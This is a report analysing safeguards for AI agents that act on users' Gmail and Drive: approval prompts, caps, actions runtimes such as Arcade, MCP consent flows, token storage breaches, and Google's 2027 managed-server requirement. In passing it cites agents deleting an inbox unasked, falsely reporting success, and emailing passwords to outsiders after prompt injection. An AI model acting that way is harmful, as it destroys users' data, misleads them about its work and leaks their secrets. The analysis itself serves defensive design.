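A cap needs no attention from the user because the software can enforce it by counting. It limits the size of an accident but doesn't make one less likely. A user who wants to delete 2,000 newsletters will reach the cap, so the software could then show the total and ask for approval once, which is also more informative than asking about each message separately.

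Advance approval works best when it is narrow. With an "Always Allow" button, approving one harmless reply could also permit messages to every future recipient. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only within set limits, such as messages to addresses at one company. People chose these limited permissions in 46% of cases with ConLeash, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

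Broader rules, such as "never delete", are harder to enforce because software must identify which tools delete things. Yan built a version in which a model sorted tools by their descriptions. In a simulation on 120 tools, it failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. When it sent uncertain cases to the user, the figure fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. The final check was ordinary code, but it relied on the model's labels, so software only partly enforced the rule. For a mailbox with 24 known tools, a developer could label them by hand.

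Users can also approve a whole plan at once. This works well when the steps are predictable, but a user who approves the step "share the budget file with Anna" can't tell which of the two files the agent will choose.

### The case for asking less often

Frequent prompts can protect users less than a few would, because people may switch them all off. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, the user had let the agent's actions go through automatically. Some had turned on a mode that skips every prompt because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. They then got no prompt even for the few operations where they would have wanted one.

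Automated review also did better in Yan's study than the overall result suggests. The model flagged all seven excess actions, but the people it asked approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. Seven scripted actions are weak evidence of how a reviewer would handle a real mailbox or an attacker, but they are a reason to doubt that sending every decision to a person is necessarily the cautious choice.

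People in the first group spent about eight seconds on each action, so 40 approvals a day would take only a little over five minutes. The larger problem is that the user has to be available 40 times, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

For most people, it would be sensible to require approval only for sending to new addresses, sharing outside the organization, permanent deletion, unusually large batches and new forwarding rules. Undo and a cap are enough for labels, drafts and small moves to the trash. Answering Anna would then require at most one approval prompt, showing the reply and the file together. Yue's agent would have stopped when it tried to clear the inbox.

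## Actions runtimes: the software between the model and the services

Someone has to write the software that enforces these limits and run it for every account the agent uses. A company can build this software or buy it. One product it can buy is an actions runtime, which sits between agents and services, holds the credentials, checks permissions, makes the calls and records them.

"Actions runtime" is mainly one seller's term for its own product. Arcade.dev, a startup founded by Alex Salazar, formerly of the identity company Okta, calls its product "the enterprise-ready actions runtime for AI agents". In November 2025 the company was promoting an "MCP runtime", according to TechIntelPro's *Arcade Authors Core MCP Security for Enterprise AI Agents* (2025). The newer name, "actions runtime", appears in Arcade's *Full Content* (2026), a copy of its website from May. Other companies sell some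 of the same functions under other names, so a buyer learns little from the term.

### Anna's request through a runtime

Suppose the user's employer has put Arcade between its assistant and Google. In the design Arcade describes, the model still plans the work and chooses the tool calls, and the runtime does the rest.

Arcade's *How Hooks Work* describes three points at which Arcade can consult software that the customer runs: when it lists the tools for a user, before each call, and after each call. At the first point, the employer could remove every tool for deleting mail from the list. The model then chooses from the remaining tools and starts, as before, by searching the mail for Anna.

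When the search call arrives, the runtime compares it with two sets of permissions. Let *A* be the operations that the employer allows this agent, and *U* the operations that the user could perform without it. Arcade allows only what is in both:

effective permissions = *A* ∩ *U*

Arcade gives the example of an HR agent that handles recruiting. If an administrator with access to the whole company's payroll asks the agent for salaries, the runtime blocks the request because payroll is outside *A*. An intern also can't use an agent with broad access to see the chief executive's pay, because that is outside the intern's *U*.

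For a file in Drive, Google probably makes the final decision on *U*. The runtime uses the user's own token, so if the user can only view the budget file, Google will refuse to share it even if the runtime allows it. The other half, *A*, depends on knowing which agent is calling. ZenML's *Gateway Patterns and Actions Runtime for Enterprise Agentic AI Deployment* (2026), a summary of a talk by Salazar, reports that MCP doesn't yet fully support strong authentication of agents. For now, a company can give each agent a separate address with its own set of tools.

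If the user has never connected Gmail, the runtime has no token for the search. It returns a link to Google's consent screen, and the call can go ahead once the user agrees. Arcade's *Authorized Tool Calling* shows this for a tool that lists email. Arcade then reuses the stored token until it expires or the user revokes it.

The runtime fetches the token from storage that the model can't see. Arcade's *Understanding ToolContext* describes an object that carries the token and the user's ID to the tool's code. Customers can write their own tools, so a carelessly written one could still expose a token, for example by saving it to a log file.

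Before the tool contacts Google, the employer's software can allow the call, deny it or change it. When the model later calls `share_file`, the software could reduce Anna's role from `editor` to `reader`. The software can also remove material, such as bank details in a message, from Google's response before the model receives it.

The runtime then records the call. Arcade advertises that every record includes the agent, the user, the scope and the policy decision. Its documentation, *Tool executions*, lists the tool and its version, the user, the status, the times, each attempt, and the inputs and outputs, which only administrators can open. It does not list the agent, the scope or the policy decision, though the records that Arcade exports to customers' security software may contain more.

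Arcade's history of tool calls is fairly new. Early in 2026, the company acknowledged that its audit logs didn't cover individual tool calls. Arcade's *Audit Logs for AI Agent Platforms* still lists only administrative changes, such as creating an API key, and the history of tool calls is separate.

To find out why Anna received the wrong budget file, an employer would check the logged inputs, which show the identifier that the model sent. Arcade's cloud service deletes these records after seven days by default, though customers can choose to keep them for up to 90 days. A self-hosted copy of Arcade logs nothing until someone turns logging on.

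### Granting access in the browser

The consent link relies on a part of MCP that Arcade proposed. In July 2025, Barbettini and Dawson pointed out in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* that MCP defined how a client gets access to a server, but not how the server gets access to a third party such as Google. Some developers worked around this by having users type secret keys into a form in the client.

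In MCP, "elicitation" means that a server asks the user for something during a tool call. At the time, a server could only send a form, and the client saw the answers. Barbettini and Dawson added a second mode, in which the server sends a web address. The standard adopted it in November 2025, and Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) contains the current rules. For Anna's request, the exchange would go like this:

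1. The client calls the mail search tool. The server has no Google token for this user, so it replies that it needs input and includes an address on its own site.
2. The client shows the user the full address and asks before opening it.
3. The server's page checks that the person in the browser is the one who made the request, then passes that person on to Google.
4. The user consents, and Google sends the browser back to the server with a code.
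5. The server exchanges the code for a token and stores it under the user's identity.
6. The client repeats the original call, and the server can now search the mail.

The client must open the page so that neither it nor the model can read what the user types. Google's token must never pass through the client, so Arcade's claim that the agent doesn't handle the credential matches the specification.

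*URL Elicitation deep dive* (Barbettini, 2026) explains, however, that the client does hold one token, which is for the MCP server. The server must not reuse that token at Google. Someone who stole it couldn't log in to Gmail with it, but could presumably call the runtime's tools, including the one that sends mail, until somebody revoked it.

SiliconANGLE's *Arcade.dev and Anthropic advance MCP with new secure authorization flow* (2025) blurred this distinction by stating that the AI application receives the access tokens for its task, although the specification forbids it from receiving Google's token. The article also relayed Arcade's overstated argument that agents couldn't send email because MCP had no way to log in to services. Developers could already get tokens through OAuth outside MCP, and Arcade itself mentions the workarounds they used. The proposal replaced these with a common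 method for any client and server that support it.

It also helps Arcade's competitors. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supports the same method in its gateway. A developer who builds a single MCP server can follow the rules without buying a runtime.

Without the check in step 3, an attacker could start a connection, receive the consent link and trick another user of the same service into opening it. If that user agreed, the server might attach their Google account to the attacker's session. The specification therefore requires the server to confirm that the same person started and finished the process. Barbettini and Dawson required this too, but their example link went straight to GitHub's authorization page, which has no information about who made the request. The current text recommends sending users to the server's own page first.

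Arcade's *Secure and Brand the Auth Flow in Production* describes such a check, which is on by default during development, and customers can connect their own for production. Scalekit's *Verify users* describes a similar check.

Until July 2026, servers could notify the client when the user had finished the process. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed that notification, so the client now repeats the call to check whether the user has finished.

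### How a runtime differs from its neighbors

Several other kinds of software do part of this work. They differ in how they would handle Anna's request and where Google's token would be.

| Product | Its part in Anna's request | Where Google's token is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent framework | Runs the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls | Wherever the developer puts it |
| MCP server | Offers `share_file` and turns the call into a request to Google | In the server |
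| MCP gateway | Gives the assistant one address for many MCP servers and can block some tools | In the gateway or the servers behind it |
| Identity provider | Confirms who the user is at sign-in | Elsewhere, unless it also sells token storage |
| Older integration software | Runs a sequence of steps that a person set up in advance | With the integration company |
| Model maker's connector | Does the whole job inside one assistant | With the model maker or the connector's operator |
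| Actions runtime | Checks, makes and records the calls of many agents | In the runtime |

One product can belong in several rows. Arcade uses an MCP gateway as the entrance to its runtime, and Solace's *Secure User-Delegated Tool Access* describes agent software that stores a separate token for each user and agent.

Since July 2026, every MCP request sent over the web has had to name the tool in its header, and Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that gateways can use this to authorize calls. A gateway could therefore block `share_file` for one agent. This weakens Arcade's argument that a gateway can't see what matters about a call, such as the user and the permission. To judge whether a particular file should go to a particular person, though, the gateway would also need the arguments and the user's identity.

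A runtime is easier to distinguish from an identity provider. An identity provider such as Okta confirms who an employee is, issues a token and has no further part in the work. In Salazar's account, which ZenML summarizes, the runtime enforces policies at every action but leaves the identities and most of the policies in the company's existing systems.

Arcade, which competes with older integration products such as Workato, MuleSoft and Zapier, says that they depend on shared service accounts and fixed sequences of steps. The point about shared accounts may no longer hold for all of them. Fixed sequences have the advantage that once a person has chosen the budget file, later runs can't pick a different one.

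Someone who only wants Claude or ChatGPT to answer Anna can use the model maker's connector. Arcade concedes that a full runtime is unnecessary overhead for single-user hobby projects. A runtime is more useful to a company with thousands of employees and several agents.

Arcade belongs in the last row of the table, according to its documentation. Composio probably does too, since Nango, which competes with both, describes Composio as a hosted platform for agents' tool calls. Auth0 Token Vault does less. Auth0 describes it as a store for the tokens that let an application use other services, and says the agent fetches the credential for the right user. The application then makes the call, so its developer has to supply the checks and the log. Scalekit's AgentKit covers at least the consent and storage parts of a runtime.

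### Keeping credentials away from the model

Arcade begins its case for runtimes by citing studies by IDC and MIT in which 88% to 95% of companies' AI pilots never reached production. It blames the difficulty of secure integration, but the failure rates don't show why the pilots failed, so the case has to rest on more specific claims.

The best-supported principle is that models shouldn't hold credentials. It appears in MCP's rules, and Nylas and Auth0 agree with it. A Google token in the model's input could leak just as Copilot's data could in EchoLeak, and a thief could keep using it after the conversation ended.

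This is a reason to keep tokens in software outside the model, which an ordinary MCP server can do. It doesn't support Arcade's further claim that storing tokens in the runtime "prevents prompt-injection-driven data exfiltration". A model without a token can still leak data by calling a tool that has one, as when Varonis' test agent emailed passwords to an outsider.

Arcade also promises that its logs turn prompt injection into "a logging event, not a breach". The attacker would still have any stolen data, though a log would help the company discover the theft and perhaps work out which customers to warn.

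### Checking every call

Google already checks on every request that the token is valid and that its scope covers the operation. A runtime can add its own rules, such as one that lets a particular agent share files only inside the company.

Salazar's demonstration didn't really test this. According to ZenML, the runtime rejected a request after the user's token was revoked, asked for consent again, and then completed the action. Google would presumably have rejected a revoked token too, so the demonstration mostly showed how easily a user can reconnect.

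To apply the added rules, Arcade sends each call to the customer's server and by default waits five seconds for an answer. If none comes, the "fail closed" setting blocks the call and the "fail open" setting lets it through. Arcade recommends "fail closed" for security checks, because with "fail open" an outage of the customer's server also switches off the check.

A research project describes the same idea in more detail and has no product to sell. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, present an open-source runtime that runs locally, inside the application that uses it. They work for China's Ministry of Public Security and two institutions in the same field. For every tool call, their runtime computes

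*D*(tool, arguments, state, policy) ∈ {allow, prompt, deny}

where "prompt" means asking a person. It goes through the rules in a fixed order. First it denies anything on a list of unsafe operations. In read-only mode, it also denies every tool that makes changes. Next come the bans for the current task, then the application's own rules, then the general rules of the chosen mode, and the first rule that matches decides. The order prevents a broad rule, such as "allow mail tools", from overriding a ban on sending during this task.

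If no rule matches, the runtime asks a person to confirm the call when the tool's description requires it, and otherwise allows the call. This default is risky because a developer who registers a sending tool and forgets to mark it as needing confirmation has in effect approved it. MCP's defaults, by contrast, treat an unlabeled tool as dangerous.

When Agentao denies a call, it tells the model not to try the same thing by other means. Because this limit is stated in the prompt, only another rule can stop the model if it tries another tool anyway.

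One of Jin and colleagues' examples is an agent that answers customers' support requests. It can draft freely, but a rule controls sending:

*D*(SendReply) = allow if confidence ≥ 0.9, otherwise deny

The model supplies the confidence value as one of the call's arguments. The software applies the threshold exactly, but it will still allow a wrong call if the model gives it a high confidence value. Models are often confidently wrong, as their false reports of success in AutomationBench showed. A rule about the number of recipients or the domain of an address would be safer, because the software can check those facts itself.

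Jin and colleagues report no measurements of how often their checks make the right decision or how much the checks slow the agent down. Their paper shows that developers can build the main parts of a runtime without a vendor, but it isn't evidence that such a runtime prevents many accidents or attacks. Others can test the runtime using the published code.

### A permitted call for a bad reason

Like a scope, the runtime's check limits what the agent may do, but not its reasons for doing it. If Anna's message also asks for the salary list and the agent tries to share it, the runtime allows the call because the user has permission to share that file and the agent has permission to share files.

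In Ji and colleagues' notation, where *T_q* is the minimal set of calls for a request, the agent can only do its job if

*T_q* ⊆ *A* ∩ *U*

but for a mailbox agent, the set on the right is enormous. It contains every file the user could share, combined with every person who could receive it. The runtime permits all of these calls, and the five that Anna's request needed are a tiny part of them.

Checking both sets of permissions stops the confused deputy attack in the HR example because payroll has nothing to do with recruiting. The check fails when the harmful call is the same kind of operation as the agent's normal work, so Arcade overstates its case when it writes that the check stops confused deputy attacks "cold". In the invoice fraud of October 2026, attackers asked agents to forward a message to an address inside the company, which few employers would forbid.

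A customer could add stricter rules to the check before each call, such as Considus' rule about where an address first appeared. To apply that rule, the runtime would need the address's source, but the call contains only the address. CaMeL has that information because it tracks data through the whole task. A runtime that receives finished calls from somebody else's agent usually won't have it, so it has to search the mailbox or ask the user.

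### Tools designed for agents

Programmers designed most APIs for programmers, who can look up exact identifiers. Arcade argues that a tool that just copies such an API makes the model guess. Its example is a sales database in which moving a deal to "negotiation" requires the company's internal ID for that stage. A tool designed for agents would accept the word and look up the ID.

ZenML reports a similar example from email. Replying through Gmail's API involves finding the thread, unpacking the message, inserting the answer, repacking it and sending it. A single reply tool can do all of this in ordinary code, which is faster and cheaper than having the model work out each step.

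Such tools very plausibly fail less often, because they give the model fewer chances to make a mistake. Some independent research supports the general idea. In Toolathlon, overlong results were associated with more failures, and a better tool could shorten them. Jin and colleagues point to SWE-agent, a 2024 research system, which showed that interface design can materially affect how well an agent edits and tests software.

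Neither result compares Arcade's tools with plain copies of the same APIs. Arcade evaluates its own tools and also publishes a ranking of public MCP servers, which ZenML sees as a potential conflict of interest. A fair test would give the same models the same tasks with each kind of tool and then check the final state of the accounts, as Toolathlon does.

Helpful tools can also hide a choice that the model or the user should make. If `share_file` accepted "the budget" instead of an identifier, the tool would have to pick one of the two similar files, and its result might not show that there were two. A better design would return both names and share nothing until the model or the user has chosen one.

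### One shared layer or many separate ones

A company with one runtime can write a rule once, revoke an agent's access in one place and search one set of records. If every team builds its own connections, some will probably store tokens badly or keep no log. Arcade makes this argument, and it is convincing for rules and records.

The argument is less clear for token storage. A company might have ten agents, each with its own store of 1,000 users' tokens. If each store has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and the company loses 100 tokens a year on average. Moving all 10,000 tokens into one store with the same 1% chance makes breaches much rarer, but each one exposes all of the tokens, so the average loss is still 100 a year.

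The shared store is safer on average only if its operator protects it better than the ten teams would have. A specialist may well do so, but its store also holds other companies' tokens, which gives attackers more reason to target it.

### When one company holds the tokens

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens from one such store to enter the systems of hundreds of companies. The store was part of Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft. It held tokens for the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, mostly their customer databases at Salesforce.

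Google's threat researchers reported that from about 8 to 18 August, the attackers used stolen tokens to copy data out of Salesforce and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. More than 700 organizations may have been affected. On 9 August, the attackers also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. They didn't need the users' passwords, and no user had to click on anything.

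Salesloft at first said that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google then found that the intruders had also accessed email, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Salesforce said the problem didn't come from a flaw in its platform. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft took Drift offline in early September. Salesloft later reported that the intruders had entered its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens from there.

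Drift wasn't an actions runtime, but a runtime's customers depend on its operator in the same way. The protections in MCP's browser consent wouldn't have helped, because they keep tokens away from the client and the model, and these attackers took the tokens from where they were stored. Per-user tokens did limit how much email the attackers could reach. Google said they could reach only the accounts that users had connected to Drift, not the rest of those companies' mail. A stolen key for a service account with domain-wide delegation could have given them access to far more.

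Composio, an AI integration company, seems to have had a breach in May 2026. Nango says the incident exposed customers' connections and API keys. Nango sells a competing product, so a buyer should read Composio's own account before comparing the two.

Vendors usually protect stored tokens with encryption. Arcade encrypts tokens before saving them to disks that are also encrypted. This protects against someone who copies the database or steals a disk, but the runtime has to decrypt a token for every call it makes. Scalekit's *The OAuth Token Security Question Every Team Should Be Asking* argues that encrypted storage alone is not enough, because attackers look for tokens in the memory of running programs. Scalekit uses a separate encryption key for each customer environment and keeps the master key out of both the database and the application. That should make a stolen database useless, though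 an intruder who controls the running software may still see the tokens it is using.

Customers can also host the runtime themselves. Arcade says that the tokens and encryption keys then stay under the customer's control. It warns that Arcade still manages the token store if customers move only the tools to their own servers. If they host the whole runtime, a breach at Arcade would no longer expose their stored tokens directly, but they have to secure and update the software, and a small company may do that less well than Arcade would.

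A token store is safer when it holds fewer tokens and each token grants less access, no matter who runs it. Arcade requests a token only when a user first needs it, so the store holds no Salesforce token for an employee who never uses the Salesforce tools. A stolen token with the narrow `drive.file` scope usually exposes far fewer files than one with the `drive` scope.

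## Rules set by the companies that hold the mail and files

Google enforces scopes such as `drive.file`, and it also decides which operations exist, how many requests a developer can make, and which software may make them, whatever the user has agreed to. Until now, it has mostly treated a program run by a language model like any other program. From 1 February 2027, AI agents will have to use tools supplied by Google to reach Gmail, Drive and the other Google Workspace services.

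### How the requirement came about

In March 2026, Google released `gws`, a tool that lets programs use Workspace through typed commands. It suited agents such as OpenClaw that run on a user's own computer. As The Next Web's *Google made Gmail and Drive easier for AI agents to use* explains, `gws` could also act as an MCP server, letting assistants such as Claude Desktop call Workspace's APIs as tools. Developers could still call the APIs directly.

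Google followed with its own hosted servers. Its *Gmail API release notes* date the preview of the Gmail server to 22 April and describe an agent reading mail, creating drafts and labeling messages. On 1 May, Google (2026) opened its Workspace MCP server to a public preview and announced usage tiers for both the server and the older APIs. It attributed the tiers to abuse of the APIs and "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning a lot of data leaving accounts by mistake. Google expected fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard quotas, and promised 90 days' notice before charging anyone.

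Google introduced the requirement on 24 November. Its *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced finished versions of the command-line tool and of MCP servers for eight services (Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks), along with new terms called the Workspace AI Tools Addendum. Lane's *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP* (2026) reports that everyone with an active Workspace developer project got an email about the change.

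*Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the central clause, which requires a tool to use "a Google MCP" if it "is or is driven by" an AI agent, an AI harness, an AI model or a service that uses one. Developers may not disguise an agent to avoid the rule, and Google can cut off a tool or suspend an account that breaks it. The clause mentions only MCP, but Google's announcement presents the command-line tool as one of two managed ways to connect agents, so using that tool presumably satisfies the rule too.

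The rules don't affect programs without AI, such as a nightly backup. It is less clear whether they cover a script that follows fixed steps but uses a model to classify each email. They probably do, because the script uses AI even though no agent chooses its actions. Smith says Google hasn't directly addressed hobby projects like this. Developers use a checkbox to declare whether an application uses AI when they set up its OAuth access, so enforcement will depend at first on their honesty.

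### Quotas and charges

An agent that keeps calling the older APIs after 1 February will break the terms, but its requests won't automatically fail. According to Smith, Google will limit it to the quotas of the free Standard Tier even if the developer has paid for more. Smith describes such an agent as working "slowly", but a small one might not be affected. Under Google's Gmail quotas from May, sending a message uses 100 units and each user gets 6,000 units a minute. That is enough to send 60 emails or move 300 messages to the trash every minute, so the quota would do little to contain an accident like Yue's.

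The new servers have a much tighter limit. These are Google's rules for Drive as of 24 November.

| | Older Drive API | Drive MCP server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Tier, per minute | 1,000,000 units (a search costs 100, a download 200) | 10,000 searches and 4,000 downloads |
| Standard Tier, per day | No limit on requests | 5,000 tool calls |
| Paid Scaled Tier, from 1 April 2027 | Charges above a daily allowance, such as 4 million searches | Charges from the first call |
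| Higher free quotas for a company's internal projects | On request | Not available |

All users of a developer's project share these quotas. If each request involves finding a budget file and downloading it, the older API allows about 3,300 requests per minute, while the MCP server's free quota allows 2,500 per day. A company whose 1,000 employees share one agent could make five Drive calls per person per day before it had to pay or wait.

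The price is low for ordinary use. *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026) gives a range of $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. An employee whose agent makes 50 requests on each of 250 working days would cost the company $1.25 to $6.25 a year. A free app with a million equally active users would owe $1.25 million to $6.25 million a year, so the makers of consumer assistants might object more than most employers.

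Google bills for some failed tool calls. When a tool runs into an error, the server usually reports it in a response that counts as successful at the network level, and Google bills for that response. An agent that keeps retrying an operation it has no permission to perform would add to the bill. Google doesn't bill for requests that fail at the network level, such as those it rejects for exceeding a quota.

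### Storing and learning from the data

The addendum also restricts what developers do with data an agent has fetched. They may process it only for "active, user-authorized tasks", according to Smith, and must delete it when the user disconnects. An assistant such as Instinct would presumably have to delete its stored copies then, without a separate request.

Google can also set a 30-day limit on how long developers keep material derived from the data, including search indexes, user profiles and an assistant's memory of past mail. Smith points out that an assistant with a long-term index of an inbox would have to rebuild the index every month or drop it. Rebuilding could cost far more than everyday use. If a mailbox holds 50,000 threads and each takes one call to read, each rebuild would use ten days of a project's free quota, or cost $5 to $25 at Parekh's prices, which adds up to $60 to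 $300 a year for one user.

Developers may not use the data to train or fine-tune models, to run evaluations, or to build a product that competes with Workspace. This protects users' mail, but developers then have to test their agents on invented or volunteered mailboxes.

### What the Gmail and Drive servers allow

Smith compared the servers with the older APIs on 26 November. The Gmail server could search and read threads, create drafts, apply labels, and move mail to trash or spam, but it couldn't download attachments. Google wrote on its quota page that the tools for sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts "require partner access and aren't generally available". If a user asked for a change to a draft, the agent would therefore have to write a second draft and leave the first one in the mailbox.

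The Drive server could search, read, copy and create files and upload new versions, but it couldn't move, rename, share or trash them. An earlier description of the preview, which Devicebase reposted, listed "permissions management" among its functions, but that may have meant only viewing who has access. Only two of the eight Drive tools on Google's quota page write anything, and the creating and copying that Smith describes would account for both.

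An agent using these servers could find Anna's message, draft a reply and find the budget file, but the user would have to send the reply and share the file. This would be true even if the user had consented to the `gmail.modify` scope.

Google's setup guide for the Gmail server, however, lists sending, replying, forwarding and updating drafts among the things agents can do, with no mention of partners in that list. The guide is undated, so Google may have opened these tools to everyone after Smith's article. Or the guide may describe the full set of tools, including those reserved for partners. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the guide also lists managing filters, which was missing from the public server on 26 November but is among the tools in Claude's Gmail connector.

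The latest dated evidence about access is from 26 November 2026, when only partners could send mail through the server. Google clearly has a working tool for sending mail, but the guide doesn't establish that every developer can use it. A developer can check by connecting a project and requesting the server's list of tools.

An agent without a tool for sending email could still pass on what it reads, because according to Smith the Chat server can send messages and the Calendar server can create events. An administrator who wants an agent to read information without disclosing it has to consider all the servers together.

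### Google's argument

Google's case for the managed tools has four parts:

1. Google designed the older APIs for programs that make predictable calls.
2. Agents decide what to do as they go, so they need user confirmations, logs and administrator controls.
3. The MCP servers and command-line tool come with these protections.
4. Agents should therefore use them.

The claim about the older APIs is broadly right, and Arcade makes a similar one when it argues for tools designed for agents. But developers can still use these APIs safely, for example by putting a confirmation step and a log in front of the Gmail API, as runtimes already do. The API leaves this work to developers, though, and some won't do it.

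Agents need the protections, as what happened to Yue's inbox showed, and Google is well placed to provide some of them. A check on Google's server applies even if the assistant's own software has poor safeguards. If agents use a separate route, Google and an employer can tell an agent's calls from those of ordinary software, and can restrict the agent without blocking a backup program.

The argument is weakest where it moves from offering the managed tools to requiring them. Google could instead require every agent to have confirmations and logs, and let developers choose how to provide them. It could check compliance through audits, since its policy already allows it to demand an audit of how an application handles user data. But audits happen only occasionally, while a server can check every call. Requiring the server therefore makes most sense for operations that could do serious harm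 before an auditor noticed, and less for reading a public calendar.

Google also says that because it manages the tools, agents receive improvements automatically. But this means they receive any change that causes them to make mistakes, perhaps before their developers have tested it. Google says the servers save money by returning summaries instead of raw data, but a summary can leave out the detail that distinguishes one budget file from another.

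### Objections from developers and customers

The announcement drew a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the controls could make it harder to build agents that use Workspace, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. Parekh calls the change a toll gate and notes that other companies, including Amazon and Salesforce, have put up their own.

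Cost is the weaker objection for most developers. It is partly addressed by Google's estimate that fewer than 1% would need to go beyond the standard tier, though Google made that estimate in May, before announcing that agents would have to use the servers. An agent that makes a few calls a day will fit within the free quota. The objection is stronger for assistants with millions of users or with long memories.

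The missing functions are a more serious problem because a developer can't buy them. If the servers don't add them before February, an independent assistant that now sends replies and shares files will have to stop doing both on 69 days' notice, even if it always asks for confirmation and has never made a mistake.

Large companies may not face the same restrictions. Smith notes that Claude's connector offers sending, forwarding and moving files, which the public servers lacked, and that Google hadn't said who qualifies as a partner. Google may have a good reason to give such powers only to companies it has vetted, since a single flaw in an email agent could affect many people. But it would then need to publish its standard and let any developer try to meet it. Without a published standard, developers can't tell whether Google is selecting partners for their security or for commercial reasons.

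Google now sets its rivals' quotas and prices and decides which functions they can offer. Because it competes with these companies, it's natural to suspect that it acted to protect Gemini, whose Tasks mode can send email and delete Drive files. A cartoon in Parekh's article shows rival assistants queuing at a toll booth while Gemini is already inside. The conflict of interest doesn't show that protecting Gemini was Google's motive, since limits on bulk copying and training would also make sense for a provider with no assistant of its own. Reserving the power to send is harder to explain that way, unless partners have to pass a demanding review.

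Google has responded to such doubts mostly by citing its record. On the day of the announcement, Thota and Calder (2026) wrote in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* that Google had protected Workspace's users, now 4 billion people and 13 million organizations, for over 20 years. That record is relevant to whether Google can run the servers securely, but not to whether it will treat competitors fairly. Parekh expects the terms to change and sees them as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid.

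### What changes for an actions runtime

A runtime can permit only what the employer allows the agent, *A*, and what the user could do, *U*. Google's rule adds a third set, *P*, the operations that the provider offers to that particular caller:

effective permissions = *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *P*

*P* used to include almost everything in the API. It is now much smaller for developers without partner access, and neither the employer nor the user can enlarge it.

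Arcade's 32 Gmail tools work through the Gmail API and, according to Arcade, can send mail, attach files, and edit drafts. The runtime is ordinary software, but an agent's model chooses the calls, and the addendum's definitions explicitly include connectors, proxies, and third-party services. The rule therefore very probably applies to the runtime. This conclusion and the consequences below are inferences from Google's terms, not from any vendor's announcement.

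From February, such a runtime would have to send its Gmail calls through Google's server, and it could keep only the tools whose operations the server offered. Composio would presumably lose its tool for permanently deleting messages in bulk, though few users are likely to miss it. Losing the tool for sending would remove a main reason to connect Gmail, so a runtime's value to its customers could depend on whether it becomes a partner. Hosting the runtime on the customer's own servers wouldn't help, because the terms apply to the software wherever it runs.

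Quotas would also matter more. According to Composio's documentation, customers who use its default OAuth application share one Google quota, while those who register their own get a separate one. If the MCP servers work the same way, all customers on a shared application would split 5,000 free calls a day for each service. A runtime provider could pay for the Scaled Tier and pass on the cost, or ask each customer to register an application with Google, which would make setup harder.

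A runtime's logs can contain the text of emails, so they may fall under the addendum's requirement that developers delete Workspace data when a user disconnects. But a company that disconnects an agent after an incident may need those logs to investigate. Recording only who called which tool and when would avoid most of the conflict, though the logs would be less useful for working out what leaked.

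The runtime would keep its other jobs, such as holding tokens and applying the employer's rules. Portkey's *Gmail MCP server* describes a gateway that already does something similar, adding its own access control and monitoring in front of Google's server. Runtimes would compete less on the quality of their Gmail tools, since all of them would depend on the same ones. They would also face more competition from Google, which at the same time announced an Agent Gateway for controlling companies' agents.

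### Microsoft's rules for Outlook and OneDrive

In late 2025, Microsoft was less restrictive about how agents connected to mail and files. Agents could reach Outlook and OneDrive through Microsoft Graph, the same API that other programs use. For Outlook, each application could make up to 10,000 requests per mailbox every ten minutes. In November 2025, Microsoft previewed its own MCP servers, including one that could send Outlook mail, but it didn't require agents to use them.

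In mid-2025, Microsoft tightened its consent rules by changing its default settings so that an administrator has to approve a third-party application before it can open employees' files in OneDrive. Previously, employees could often give that approval themselves. The rule covers agents and ordinary programs alike, so nobody has to decide whether a script that calls a model counts as an agent. Employers can still choose which assistant to use, including a competitor of Copilot.

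Requiring administrator approval has drawbacks too. An employee may wait weeks for an administrator to approve a harmless tool, and one approval can cover an agent that later gains new abilities within the same permissions. Microsoft set these rules more than a year before Google's deadline and may have tightened them since, so moving to Outlook may not let developers avoid restrictions like Google's.
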